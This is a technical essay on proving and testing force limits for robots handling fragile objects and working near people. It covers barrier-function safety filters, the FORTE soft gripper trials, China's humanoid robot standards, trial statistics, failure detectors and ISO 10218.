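Air pressure affects the tip's acceleration, so the tip's speed changes only after a moment. The barrier function therefore has to include both the tip's distance from the edge and the speed at which it approaches. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe this as a recurring difficulty with force limits, because it makes a valid barrier function harder to find. Dickson and colleagues took their barrier function from earlier work and proved that an arm that obeys their model and starts inside the polygon stays inside it.

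The hardware test used an arm of two 12.2 cm segments that moved in a plane. An overhead camera tracked printed markers on the arm, and a flexible plastic sheet on a force gauge was the surface. The command was a slow, fixed rise and fall in air pressure that pushed the tip into the sheet. It ran first without the filter, then with three settings of the filter's constants.

| Filter setting | Peak force in simulation (% of limit) | Peak force on hardware (% of limit) |
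|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 121 |
| Low caution | 95 | 91 |
| Medium caution | 58 | 83 |
| High caution | 0 | Under 1 |

The filter kept the force below the limit at every setting, and without it the soft arm exceeded the limit by a fifth. The most cautious setting kept the force low by never really touching the sheet, so it would be useless for a task that requires contact.

At medium caution, the real arm came much closer to the limit than the simulation had predicted. Without the filter, the simulation overestimated the force, because the real sheet blocked the arm while the modelled surface simply gave way. The limit held despite these errors, but the conditions were favourable. The team tested one surface, had measured its stiffness, and had adjusted its position by hand until first contact matched the simulation. They report no repeated trials.

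Dickson and colleagues also report that the tip exceeded its force limit in both simulation and hardware when the constants were very large. They attribute this mainly to the arm moving too far between one calculation and the next. The proof covers only the tip, and in some tests another part of the arm pressed on the plate while the tip stayed within its limit.

### How the guarantee breaks

Such a failure can arise in the gripper example if the object is three times stiffer than the model assumes, 1,500 N/m instead of 500, and the controller runs at 12 Hz. At 1 N, the filter still lets the fingers close at 10 mm/s. They close by 0.83 mm before the next update, which adds 1.25 N and raises the force to 2.25 N. The filter then opens the fingers slightly, and the force falls to 1.94 N one step later, but a thin shell may already have cracked.

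It takes both faults to break the limit. With the right stiffness, the same step would end at 1.42 N. With a controller that updated continuously, the stiffer object would only make the force approach the limit three times faster. For a step of length T, the force stays within the limit if

(true stiffness / modelled stiffness) × αT ≤ 1

With α = 5, the filter running at 12 Hz tolerates an object up to 2.4 times as stiff as the model, and at 25 Hz up to five times as stiff.

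This tolerance exists only because the gripper measures force. A filter that limits position, like Dickson and colleagues', would convert a 2 N limit into 4 mm of permitted compression. An object three times as stiff could then be squeezed with 6 N, no matter how fast the controller ran.

### What the proof takes for granted

Any proof that contact force stays below a limit depends on a contact model, an accurate sensor, a short delay, motors that follow their commands, and a known damage limit. Holding a strawberry in a two-finger gripper tests each of these assumptions.

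An engineer can allow for differences in strawberries' firmness by designing for the stiffest berry. Modelling a stiffness of 1,500 N/m instead of 500 lowers the permitted speed at 1 N from 10 to 3.3 mm/s, so the grasp takes longer but the force stays below the limit. Changes in the type of contact are harder to allow for. Zhang and colleagues explain that contact switches abruptly between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding, and that a single barrier function often stops being valid at the switch. For example, a berry that rolls between the fingers or catches on its neighbour no longer behaves like the spring in the model.

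If the sensor reads 0.5 N too low, the filter holds the true force at 2.5 N while the display shows 2 N. Subtracting the largest expected error from the limit corrects for this. A strawberry takes so little force to lift that the robot could still lift it under the lower limit. The 100 g object in the first worked example needed 1.48 N during an ordinary lift, so lowering the limit to 1.5 N would leave a margin of only 0.02 N.

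Delay can push the force past the limit even when the stiffness is known exactly and the sensor is perfect. If the 12 Hz controller acts on readings that are one cycle old and the fingers close as fast as the filter permits, a force that starts at 1 N peaks at about 2.15 N on the fourth step. Lowering α from 5 to 3 per second removes the overshoot.

The filter also assumes that the motors produce the speed it commands. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) notes that the guarantee still holds on a real arm if the motor controller approaches the commanded speed quickly enough and the designer tightens the limit to cover the remaining error. Morton and Pavone object that this condition fails in fast movements and rules out compliant control, in which the arm deliberately yields to contact. Gripping a strawberry slowly probably satisfies the condition, but stopping suddenly may not.

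The damage limit is the weakest premise. The force that damages a strawberry varies from grasp to grasp, and bruising depends on the contact area and how long the squeeze lasts as well as the force. An engineer would have to set the limit from trials on a sample of fruit. The full claim would then be that the force stays below 2 N and that 2 N bruises only a small share of berries. The barrier function proves only the first part, so the second remains a statistical estimate.

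In *Robust Adaptive Safe Robotic Grasping with Tactile Sensing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested these ideas on real fragile objects, including laboratory glassware. Their filter limits the contact force while keeping the grip secure, using touch sensors to estimate where and how hard each finger presses. They compared several versions of the filter. The one that gave the strongest protection with the least unnecessary caution added a disturbance observer, which continuously estimates the gap between the model's prediction and what actually happens. Such an observer helps when the contact model is inaccurate, but it cannot determine the force at which a particular flask will crack.

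### When contact begins abruptly

The spring model also avoids a problem that arises when objects are modeled as rigid. Rigid objects exert force on each other only when the gap between them is zero, so the gap φ and the force γ satisfy γφ = 0. The force changes abruptly at the moment of touch, so a program cannot calculate how a slightly different command would change it, and the quadratic program needs that calculation.

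Many simulators avoid this by smoothing the contact. They replace the rule with γφ = κ, where κ is a small positive number, so that the force rises gradually as the gap narrows. With κ = 0.0001 N·m, for example, a finger 0.4 mm from an object already exerts 0.25 N on it in the model.

Lee, Kim and Sloth (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics*, built a safety filter on a smoothed contact model. At each step, the filter predicts the next contact force with a straight-line approximation and corrects the command if the predicted margin below the limit is too small. They tested it in simulation on a box pressed against the floor, a box pushed across a surface, a box tipped on its edge and a hopping robot. Without a filter, the force peaked between 8 and 33 per cent above the limit. With a standard barrier function, the force still exceeded the limit, by less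 than 1 per cent, because the straight-line prediction was sometimes too low.

Lee and colleagues address this by adding a fixed safety margin. They ran simulations close to the limit, recorded how far the true force exceeded the prediction, and lowered the permitted force by a high value from that record. This eliminated all violations in the test runs. With the margin, the robot also tipped the box over, which it failed to do with the standard filter.

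The proof shows that contact force stays below the limit if the prediction error never exceeds the margin. But the margin comes from 8 to 40 simulated runs per setting, so a larger error could still occur in a situation those runs did not include. A margin also narrows the range of safe grip forces. For an object that needs 1.48 N to hold and breaks at 2 N, a margin of 0.3 N would shrink that range from 0.52 N to 0.22 N.

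Surprisingly, reducing the smoothing, which κ controls, made each prediction more accurate but did not always make the robot safer. This is because κ also changes how the simulated contact responds, and therefore which commands the filter sends. The safe values of κ differed between systems. The safety argument must therefore justify the choice of κ, which programmers might otherwise make for numerical convenience. Lee and colleagues' guarantee covers only the smoothed model, in which forces act across a gap. They showed how a second margin could extend it to unsmoothed contact, but did not test that extension or run the filter on a real robot.

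### Filters around learned policies

Nobody can yet prove much about a policy with billions of parameters, so engineers try to prove properties of a filter between the policy and the motors. According to the 2026 survey by Kim and colleagues, such a filter can work with any policy without changing it. If the filter runs fast enough, it can also check each movement in an action chunk before the motors carry it out, without waiting for the policy's next decision.

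According to Zhang and colleagues, a vision-language-action model in current systems may recognise that an object is fragile and choose a sensible way to approach it, but the layer below limits the force. Either layer can fail without the other, so a robot can follow a good plan and still squeeze too hard.

Both surveys are cautious about what the filters guarantee. Kim and colleagues call the guarantees for contact conditional because the filters rely on simplified contact models or on observers that compensate for the models' errors. They list weak formal support for long, contact-heavy tasks among the field's persistent gaps. For liquids and goods that change shape, where nobody can write down a good contact model, researchers train the filter on data. Kim and colleagues consider these learned filters useful safeguards, supported mostly by experiments rather than strict guarantees. Zhang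 and colleagues add that no common benchmark compares safety methods on the same contact task.

Some newer systems use a vision-language model to write the barrier function from images. The filter may then perfectly enforce a limit that is only a guess. If the model misidentifies a thin wine glass as a sturdy tumbler and sets the limit at 10 N when 2 N would be right, the filter will allow 10 N. An assurance case for such a system would need evidence of how often the model misjudges objects, which a proof about the filter does not provide.

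### Predicting where the arm and a person could be

Limiting fingertip force doesn't protect people from the rest of the arm. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) addresses that danger with reachability analysis, which computes a region certain to contain every position something could reach within a given time. The paper's system, SARA shield, extends an earlier one that Thumm and Althoff designed for learned policies.

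In every control cycle, the program plans one step of the intended movement followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. It then computes all the space each part of the arm could occupy before it stops, and all the space each part of the person's body could reach in that time. The program assumes that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. If braking took 0.25 seconds and the position measurement were 0.05 seconds old, a hand could be up to 0.48 m, plus the measurement error, from its measured position.

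If the two regions don't overlap, the step is safe. If they do, contact is possible, and the program checks whether the arm could trap the person. Trapping requires a table, a wall or another part of the arm on the far side of the body part, a gap narrow enough to hold it, and arm movement that closes the gap. The program then compares the arm's kinetic energy with a limit for that body part and type of contact. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. Since the robot starts from a standstill and always has a verified stop in reserve, the same argument applies to every later step.

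The distinction between trapped and free contact matters most for sharp shapes. Thumm and colleagues take their energy limits partly from ISO 10218 and partly from experiments on skin damage. For an edge that strikes a hand, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away and 0.02 joules if it is trapped. If the arm's effective mass at the contact were 4.3 kg, it would reach those limits at about 0.42 and 0.10 m/s.

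To measure how much different safety rules slow the robot, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the robot's workspace. They then simulated how much of its planned movement the robot would complete under each rule.

| Safety rule (blunt tool) | Movement completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone comes within 1.17 m | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
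| Brake at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% |
| Allow low-energy contact, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| Allow low-energy contact, with separate limits for trapped and free contact | 92.6% |

The robot stood still during the recordings, so people could not react to it. A test with a moving robot gave similar figures, 93.7 per cent for SARA shield and 55.9 per cent for last-moment braking.

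The team tested the energy limits without human subjects. The robot struck a certified force gauge five times for each of four tool shapes and five body parts, and no reading exceeded its limit. It also struck a swinging pendulum at five energy settings and with up to six weights, and the pendulum never gained more energy than the setting allowed. These results support the calculation of the arm's energy but don't test the injury limits, which for sharp tools are based on the assumption that human skin resembles the dew claws used in the experiments.

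The guarantee requires a map of everything that could trap someone and measurements of the person's position with a known maximum error and delay, for which the team used motion-tracking equipment. It also assumes that people don't actively move into a painful contact. Someone who stumbles could break both that assumption and the 1.6 m/s limit. The proof covers the first impact. A separate force sensor and a simple reaction rule, which took up to 100 milliseconds, limited the squeeze that follows.

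Fragile objects add a further difficulty because the designer sets the tool's shape in advance. A gripper holding a drinking glass may count as blunt until the glass breaks. The limit for a trapped hand then drops from 0.49 to 0.02 joules, but the program would keep using the higher limit. Treating every glass as a sharp edge from the start would avoid this and might barely affect the robot's performance. In the simulations, the robot completed 92.5 per cent of its movement with sharp tools, almost the same as with blunt ones.

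The shield's braking can also conflict with the limit on grip force, because stopping hard while lowering an object raises the force needed to hold it. If a force filter kept the grip below that force, the object would fall even though the shield and the filter both worked as their designers had proved.

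## A raspberry gripper, China's 85 per cent pass mark and what trials can show

The usual evidence that a robot can handle a raspberry safely is a count of trials, because no proof can establish how hard a raspberry may be squeezed. FORTE, a gripper from the University of Texas at Austin, lifted raspberries in ten trials out of ten. From April 2027, a Chinese national standard will set a pass mark for humanoid robots of at least 85 per cent success in grasping objects that deform or break easily. How well either figure predicts success with the next raspberry depends on the number of trials, the choice of objects and the definition of failure.

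### Air channels in a soft finger

*FORTE* (Shang, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a finger 3D-printed in one piece from a rubbery plastic. It bends around whatever presses on it, which spreads the load. Air channels 2 mm wide run just beneath its inner and outer faces. When the finger bends, the channels change shape, which changes the air pressure inside them. Each finger has three pairs of channels, and small sensors behind the finger compare the pressure in the inner and outer channels of each pair 2,000 times a second.

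The team trained a program to convert pressure into newtons, using paired readings from closing the gripper on force gauges with six differently shaped tips, 40 times each. The program also receives each sensor's average over the last 2.5, 5 and 10 seconds, because the plastic slowly relaxes under load and the sensors drift. Its typical error is 0.19 N for forces up to 8 N. FORTE starts each grip at 0.25 N, which Shang and colleagues describe as about the lowest force they can set with an error of that size. The true force could easily be as low as 0.06 N or as high as 0.44 N.

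The program detects slip from vibration. A slipping object usually alternately sticks and slides, and each jerk disturbs the air in the channels. Every 2 milliseconds, the program takes the last 0.2 seconds of each signal and finds the strongest vibration between 10 and 50 Hz, measured in decibels. It keeps the latest 15 values, which span about 30 milliseconds. If they rise at every step, it computes their variance, a measure of how spread out they are, and averages it over the finger's three sensors. An average above 2 dB² counts as a slip. A rise of 0.5 dB per step gives a variance of nearly 5 dB², enough to trigger the detector, while a rise of 0.2 dB gives less than 1. A constant hum doesn't trigger it, however loud, because the values don't rise.

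The detector typically responds within 100 milliseconds. Shang and colleagues set its threshold using only an apple and a jam jar, then left it unchanged for everything else. But the cup controller needed a new calibration for each kind of object.

### 310 lifts

In each trial, a person placed an object between the open fingers, at varying angles. The gripper closed until it sensed contact, tightened to 0.25 N and rose at 5 mm/s. Whenever the detector registered a slip, the gripper closed a little further. The team tested 31 kinds of object ten times each, and repeated the trials with two simpler methods. One closed the gripper fully, and the other kept the starting grip throughout.

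| Objects | Closed fully | Starting grip only | FORTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile and rigid, such as raw eggs and potato chips | 20 of 60 | 64 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Fragile and soft, such as raspberries and muffins | 0 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Slippery, such as billiard balls and soda cans | 80 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Everyday, such as apples and soup cans | 80 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 68 of 80 |

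Shang and colleagues report an overall success rate of 91.9 per cent (285 of 310), although the category counts add up to 286. The rate for fragile objects was 98.6 per cent.

Slip detection contributed little to that second figure. The starting grip alone lifted 134 of the 140 fragile objects, while FORTE lifted 138, and the raw egg was the only fragile object that slipped in any trial. Most of the others weigh so little that 0.25 N is ample. With a coefficient of friction of 0.5, a 4 g raspberry needs only 0.04 N per finger, while a 231 g apple needs 2.3 N. Slip detection made nearly all the difference for the apple. A heavy, easily damaged object, such as a ripe peach or a thin glass full of water, would be a harder test of the whole system than a raspberry.

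The soft fingers also helped prevent damage. A raw egg and a chocolate ball each survived all ten trials in which the gripper closed fully. Full closure broke the surface of eight other kinds of fragile object and permanently deformed three more.

Shang and colleagues give no formal criterion for damage, only those descriptions. They report no grip forces from these trials and describe no later inspection of the fruit. The 98.6 per cent therefore measures lifts without obvious damage, and hidden bruises could have gone unnoticed.

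### Slips that the detector missed

FORTE's slip detector caught 122 of the 145 slips in its trials, or 84 per cent, and gave no false alarms. UT Austin's own account, *Robot Hands So Sensitive They Can Grab a Potato Chip*, says that FORTE "recognized 93% of slips", but 93 per cent is the detector's accuracy over all 310 trials, including the 165 in which nothing slipped.

All 23 missed slips ended in failed lifts. Ten involved a hard-boiled egg and ten a box of Pocky biscuit sticks, neither of which FORTE ever lifted. Both were so slippery against the fingers that they slid smoothly, without the jerks the detector needs to recognise a slip. In the other three, two raw eggs and an apple rolled out sideways. In the only other failed lift, the detector registered a Pringles can slipping, but the gripper's motor, which accepts 25 commands a second, could not tighten fast enough to catch it.

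This weakness matters for assurance because smooth sliding is most likely on low-friction surfaces, where the grip is already least secure. A wet laboratory flask might behave more like the Pocky box than the jam jar. Shang and colleagues suggest texturing the fingers or adding a second kind of sensor.

They also report temperature as a limitation. By a simple calculation, warming air sealed in a rigid channel by one degree from room temperature would raise its pressure by about 350 pascals, more than the sensors' range of about 250. The real effect should be smaller, because the finger stretches and some of the air sits in tubing away from the surface, but fruit straight from a cold store could still shift the readings. That drift would affect both the force estimate and the slip detector.

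### A pass mark in a national standard

China's market regulator announced the country's first six national standards for humanoid robots on 15 October 2026, according to CCTV's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). Five set technical requirements, and the sixth covers platforms for testing robots in simulation. All six take effect on 1 April 2027.

The grasping figures are in the part on task operation, GB/T 48317.5-2026. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that a robot should succeed in at least 90 per cent of one-armed grasps of rigid objects, and at least 85 per cent when the object deforms or breaks easily. Under the same part, a robot should also be able to move a 15 kg load. Eastmoney's *首批人形机器人国家标准发布* (2026) describes the part as a recommended standard. It does not by itself stop a company from selling a robot that misses the figures, although a buyer could write them into a contract.

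E Lei, who is responsible for standards at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, told Beijing Daily that the figures are a "floor", not a "ceiling". The centre led the drafting of the part on motion control, not the part on grasping, so E was speaking about the set as a whole. E said the figures came from repeated discussions with large manufacturers, start-ups and users. One purpose is to make companies' claims comparable. Until now, two makers of sorting robots could both advertise parcels per hour but count them differently.

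Success rates are comparable only if they come from the same test. Beijing Daily gives no number of trials, list of objects or definition of damage for the 85 per cent figure. Work on a set of standard test methods began on 13 August 2026, two months before the announcement. Securities Times's *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动* (2026) reports that the set will have seven standards. It lists perception, planning and motion control among their subjects but does not mention grasping.

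Other documents may fill part of the gap. An industry standard, YD/T 6770-2026, has been in force since 1 June 2026. It specifies how to set up a test, build a library of tasks and calculate results, both in simulation and on real robots, according to Economic Information Daily's *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (2026). Xinhua's *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (2026) describes a government draft that calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including standards for test and evaluation methods.

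The missing details could change which robots pass. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 trials and passes any robot that succeeds in at least 17. A robot with a true success rate of 75 per cent would pass 23 per cent of the time, while one that exactly meets the 85 per cent mark would fail 35 per cent of the time. With 200 trials and a threshold of 170, the weaker robot would pass less than once in a thousand attempts.

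The figure also combines harmless failures with damaging ones. Amazon's stowing robots succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts and damaged 0.24 per cent of items, but another robot could have the same success rate and damage an item in every failed attempt. The Chinese standards deal with injury separately, for example by recommending a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people.

### How many trials a claim needs

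The simplest case is a test without failures. If a robot fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 trials, this bound is close to 3/n. "95 per cent confidence" means that, across many such tests, the method will give a bound that is too low in at most one in 20.

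| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The top row shows the plastic cup that survived all five trials under each of the three control rules. Five successes are compatible with a controller that ruins nearly half the cups it handles. FORTE's ten raspberries are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent. Pooling all 140 fragile objects, with two failures, lowers the upper bound to 4.4 per cent, but that bound applies only to an equal mix of the same 14 kinds of object.

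To show a success rate of at least 85 per cent, a robot needs 19 trials without a failure. For 90 per cent it needs 29. A robot that fails once can still support the 85 per cent claim, but it needs 30 trials in total, and one that fails twice needs 40. The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance, because extending the test after each failure until the result looks good would invalidate the bound.

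A longer test is also fairer to the manufacturer. Completing 19 trials without a failure gives the same assurance that a robot meets the 85 per cent mark as completing 40 trials with no more than two failures. But a robot that truly succeeds 95 per cent of the time has a 38 per cent chance of passing the shorter test and a 68 per cent chance of passing the longer one.

Large samples give much more precise estimates. Amazon recorded 244 damaged items in 100,000 attempts, which puts the damage rate between about 0.21 and 0.28 per cent if the attempts were independent.

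For injury, the relevant measure is usually the rate of dangerous failures per hour. If these failures occur at random at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when T is about 3/λ. Showing a rate below one in a million per hour, as ISO 13849-1 requires for performance level d, would therefore take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years of continuous running for one robot, or 125 days for a thousand. Strictly, the count would have to start again from zero after any software update that changed the robot's behaviour.

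Engineers reach such rates by combining tests of components with an argument about the design. Suppose a stop circuit has two channels, each of which fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and an automatic check every eight hours finds any failed channel. If the failures are independent, both channels will fail within the same eight hours less than once in a billion hours. But a single cause, such as a power surge, can disable both. If 2 per cent of failures disabled both channels, the rate would be about once in five million hours, still within the target. Each channel needs about 300,000 hours of testing, which a hundred test units can complete in four months.

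This approach needs parts whose failures are understood separately, and a learned policy has none. Two copies of the same network would make the same mistake on the same image, so duplicating it achieves little, and testing the whole policy for millions of hours is rarely practical. It is usually better to give the task of protecting people to a simpler system.

### Which objects the number covers

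All these bounds assume that the trials are a random sample of the work the robot will do. FORTE, for example, lifted a raw egg in eight trials out of ten and a hard-boiled egg in none. Even a thousand more trials with the raw egg would not have revealed the failure with the hard-boiled one.

The number of different objects can therefore matter more than the number of trials. FORTE failed every trial with two of the 31 kinds of object tested. If those 31 were a random sample of the things a household robot meets, we could say with 95 per cent confidence that it would always fail with at most 19 per cent of such things. But the team chose them to cover particular difficulties, so that bound is only indicative. Repeating each test ten times shows fairly well how FORTE handles those 31 kinds of object, but adds little about how it would handle others.

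The choice of test objects can also decide which gripper passes. If a tester used FORTE's slippery and everyday objects to represent the rigid ones in the Chinese standard, FORTE would score 87 per cent and miss the 90 per cent mark. The gripper that closed fully would score 94 per cent and pass, although it damaged 11 of the 13 kinds of fragile object on which the team tested it. Removing the hard-boiled egg, which is not really rigid, would raise FORTE's score to 92.5 per cent, so it would pass without any change to the robot.

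A test can also mislead if its conditions differ from those on the packing line. Suppose a line handles 90 per cent dry berries and 10 per cent wet ones, and the robot never damages a dry berry but damages a fifth of the wet ones. Its true failure rate is 2 per cent, but a test with 299 dry berries would produce no failures and appear to establish a rate below 1 per cent. An engineer who recognises beforehand that wetness may matter can avoid this by testing wet and dry berries separately and combining the two failure rates in the proportions found on the line.

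FORTE's trials also left out much of what a working robot does. A person put the object between the fingers, so the results don't include errors in finding it. The arm moved slowly and straight up, and nobody bumped it. A claim about a robot that unpacks groceries would need trials of the complete task.

The Chinese standard for test platforms is attractive partly because simulation makes large samples quick to collect. A robot can complete 2,995 simulated grasps overnight. But the resulting 0.1 per cent bound on the failure rate applies to simulated fruit, and a smaller set of physical trials has to show that grasps of real fruit fail at a similar rate and in similar ways.

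### Comparing two policies

Developers often need many trials to tell whether a new policy is better than the old one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 85 and 95 per cent, a team needs about 140 trials of each policy. In FORTE's tests on fragile objects, slip detection raised successes from 134 to 138 out of 140, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. For everyday objects, successes rose from 1 to 68 out of 80, an improvement that is clear without a statistical test.

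How trials are run matters as much as how many there are. If a team tests the old policy in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, a warmer room could favour one of them, particularly with sensors like FORTE's. An operator who knows which policy is running may also place the object a little more helpfully. Toyota Research Institute's evaluation *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) addressed both problems by randomising the order of the trials and keeping them blind, so the people running them did not know which policy they were testing. It compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one, on real robots and in simulation.

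Robot trials are slow, so researchers are tempted to check the results as they come in and stop once the difference seems convincing. With an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level, checking five times at regular intervals raises the chance of a false finding to about 14 per cent. A sequential test allows repeated checking without this increase.

In one simple version, the team runs policies A and B in pairs and keeps a score that starts at 1. The score is multiplied by 1.5 when only A succeeds and by 0.5 when only B succeeds, and it stays the same when both succeed or both fail. If the policies are equally good, a rise and a fall are equally likely, so on average the score stays at 1. The chance of it ever reaching 20 is therefore at most one in 20, however often the team checks. The score can reach 20 after eight wins for A and no losses, or after ten wins and one loss. The team can then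 stop and conclude that A is better, with the same 5 per cent risk of error as in a test of fixed length.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a more efficient sequential test for the small samples common in robotics. It lets a team stop early when the difference between two policies is large and continue when it is small.

For fragile objects, the team would need to compare damage rates as well as task success. Comparing damage rates takes more trials because damage is rarer.

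### Detecting a failure as it happens

Trials before use provide an estimate of how often a robot will fail. A runtime failure detector is designed to recognise individual failures while the robot is working, so that the robot can stop, try again or call for help. FORTE's slip detector is a simple example. For learned policies, the detector usually scores how unusual the current images, sensor readings or planned movements are, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

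Failures are rare and expensive to collect, so it helps to set the threshold from successful runs alone. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, does this with a statistical method called conformal prediction. In its simplest form, an engineer records the highest score in each of 99 successful runs, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 95th. If the next successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the new ranking, so it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold.

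This guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed failures, which matter more when the object is fragile. FORTE's detector raised no false alarms in 165 trials without a slip, but it missed the slip in 23 of 145 trials with one. If a policy failed in 15 per cent of attempts and a detector caught 84 per cent of the failures, 2.4 per cent of attempts would end in an undetected failure. But misses tend to cluster on particular objects, and FORTE's detector would be useless for packing Pocky boxes, for example.

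An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act. An object in free fall drops 5 cm in 100 milliseconds, so a detector as fast as FORTE's may report a dropped flask only after it is out of reach. A crushed object may be damaged before the alarm. Detectors are better suited to failures that develop slowly, such as an arm that keeps pressing on a plug that will not go in.

False alarms reduce safety as well as speed. At Amazon's pace of 224 items an hour, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent would stop the robot about 11 times an hour. If a worker has to enter the cell after each stop, the detector protects the goods but exposes the worker to the arm more often. Staff may also start to ignore alarms, including real ones.

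The detector needs its own trials. To show at 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 99 per cent of failures, an engineer would have to see it catch 299 failures in a row. A policy that fails once in a hundred attempts would need about 30,000 attempts to produce that many failures. The engineer could instead cause failures deliberately, by wetting the glass or pulling at the cup, but would then have to show that these resemble failures in ordinary use.

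## ISO 10218 and the force a robot may exert on a person

ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the main international standard for protecting people who work near industrial robots. The current edition came out in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It limits how hard a robot may press on or strike a person. A robot can meet all of these limits and still crush a strawberry, and trials with raspberries and eggs measure that kind of damage.

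### What the 2025 edition changed

Part 1 of the standard covers the robot as the manufacturer sells it (the arm and its controller), and Part 2 covers the finished installation. Nelson Shea (2025) points out in *Warning! Explicit Content* that Part 2 also applies to a factory that buys the equipment and puts it together itself. Nelson Shea led the committee that wrote the standard and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. The previous edition, from 2011, will probably remain available until spring 2027. In Europe, the new edition has had a formal role in machinery law since September 2026.

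Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes Class I as very weak robots that can reasonably be judged to pose no significant hazard. Their safety functions usually need only performance level b, which allows dangerous failures up to ten times as often as level d. Class II contains all other industrial robots, the great majority. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that Part 1 includes a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot, so a manufacturer can't just declare a robot weak.

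The list of safety functions is also much longer. The old Part 1 required only a few, according to Nelson Shea, and the new one requires more than 20. The old edition also applied one demanding grade, level d with a design that survives any single fault, to nearly all of them. Part 2 now has an annex that gives each function its own default level. A designer can accept the default or justify a different level with a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions gives these examples:

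| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions when someone presses the button | c |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazardous functions that a guard or sensor is there to control | d |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop when a worker near the robot lets go of a switch | d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the speed at or below 250 mm/s | d |

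The protective stop probably has a higher level than the emergency stop because it works automatically, while an emergency stop helps only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time.

The new edition also includes ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. The specification's limits on contact between robots and people are now in Part 2.

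### The gripper and the workpiece are part of the assessment

Assessment under Part 2 covers a "robot application", which Nelson Shea defines as including the gripper or other tool, the intended use, the task program and the workpiece (the object the robot handles). An arm that packs foam balls in the morning and wine glasses in the afternoon is therefore running two applications.

Manufacturers often sell collaborative robots as safe to work beside. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Nelson Shea asked a safety conference in 2016 about a robot with limited power and force that is handling a knife, "is this an acceptable collaborative application?" The arm's force limit isn't enough to answer that, because a blade or a cracked jar can cut with very little force.

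DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), practical guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes large, angular or heavy workpieces as unsuitable for robots that protect people only by limiting force. It also warns that calling a machine a "lightweight robot" does not show that it is safe.

DGUV tells users to measure contact forces again after a program change, because the arm may then take a different path past the worker. Retraining a learned policy can also change the arm's path. A team that updates its policy every week would have to repeat the measurements each time, or show that separate safety functions keep the robot within its limits whatever the policy commands.

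Part 2 also excludes several hazards that matter for fragile goods, which ISO (2025) lists on its page for the standard. It covers laboratory automation, but not hazards from loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids. If a robot carries a flask of acid, Part 2 covers a blow from the arm or the flask, but the danger of spilled acid needs a separate assessment. The can of bear repellent in Robbinsville would probably raise the same problem. Part 2 also excludes hygiene requirements and food-processing hazards, so it offers little help with glass fragments in jam. It does not cover places open to the public, such as a supermarket aisle, or the hazards that arise when a robot drives around.

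### Keeping a distance

A fence is the simplest safeguard, but it does not protect a worker who goes inside to clear a fault. The standard does not require a fence. Nelson Shea explains that a "robot cell" is any application with adequate safeguards, which can be laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions.

IBF Solutions lists three methods for shared workspaces. In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm directly. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track people, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person but must not press or strike too hard.

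Separation monitoring depends on how far the person and the robot can travel before the arm stops. Suppose the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake from 1 m/s. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m in those 0.4 seconds. The arm covers 0.10 m before it starts to brake and 0.15 m while braking. If the scanner can misplace a person by 0.1 m, the robot has to start stopping while the person is still 0.99 m away. At 0.25 m/s with the same deceleration, the required distance is about 0.41 m.

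Keeping the robot away from people protects them equally well from a fast arm, a hot tool or broken glass, because nothing touches them. But the robot gets less work done, as Thumm and colleagues' simulations showed, and each stop puts extra load on its grip.

If a fruit-handling robot also uses its cameras to watch for people, the cameras, their software and the stop they trigger form a safety function and need the corresponding performance level. A camera system that finds 99 per cent of peaches is useful in an orchard, but the same detection rate for people would be unacceptable if the cameras were the only protection.

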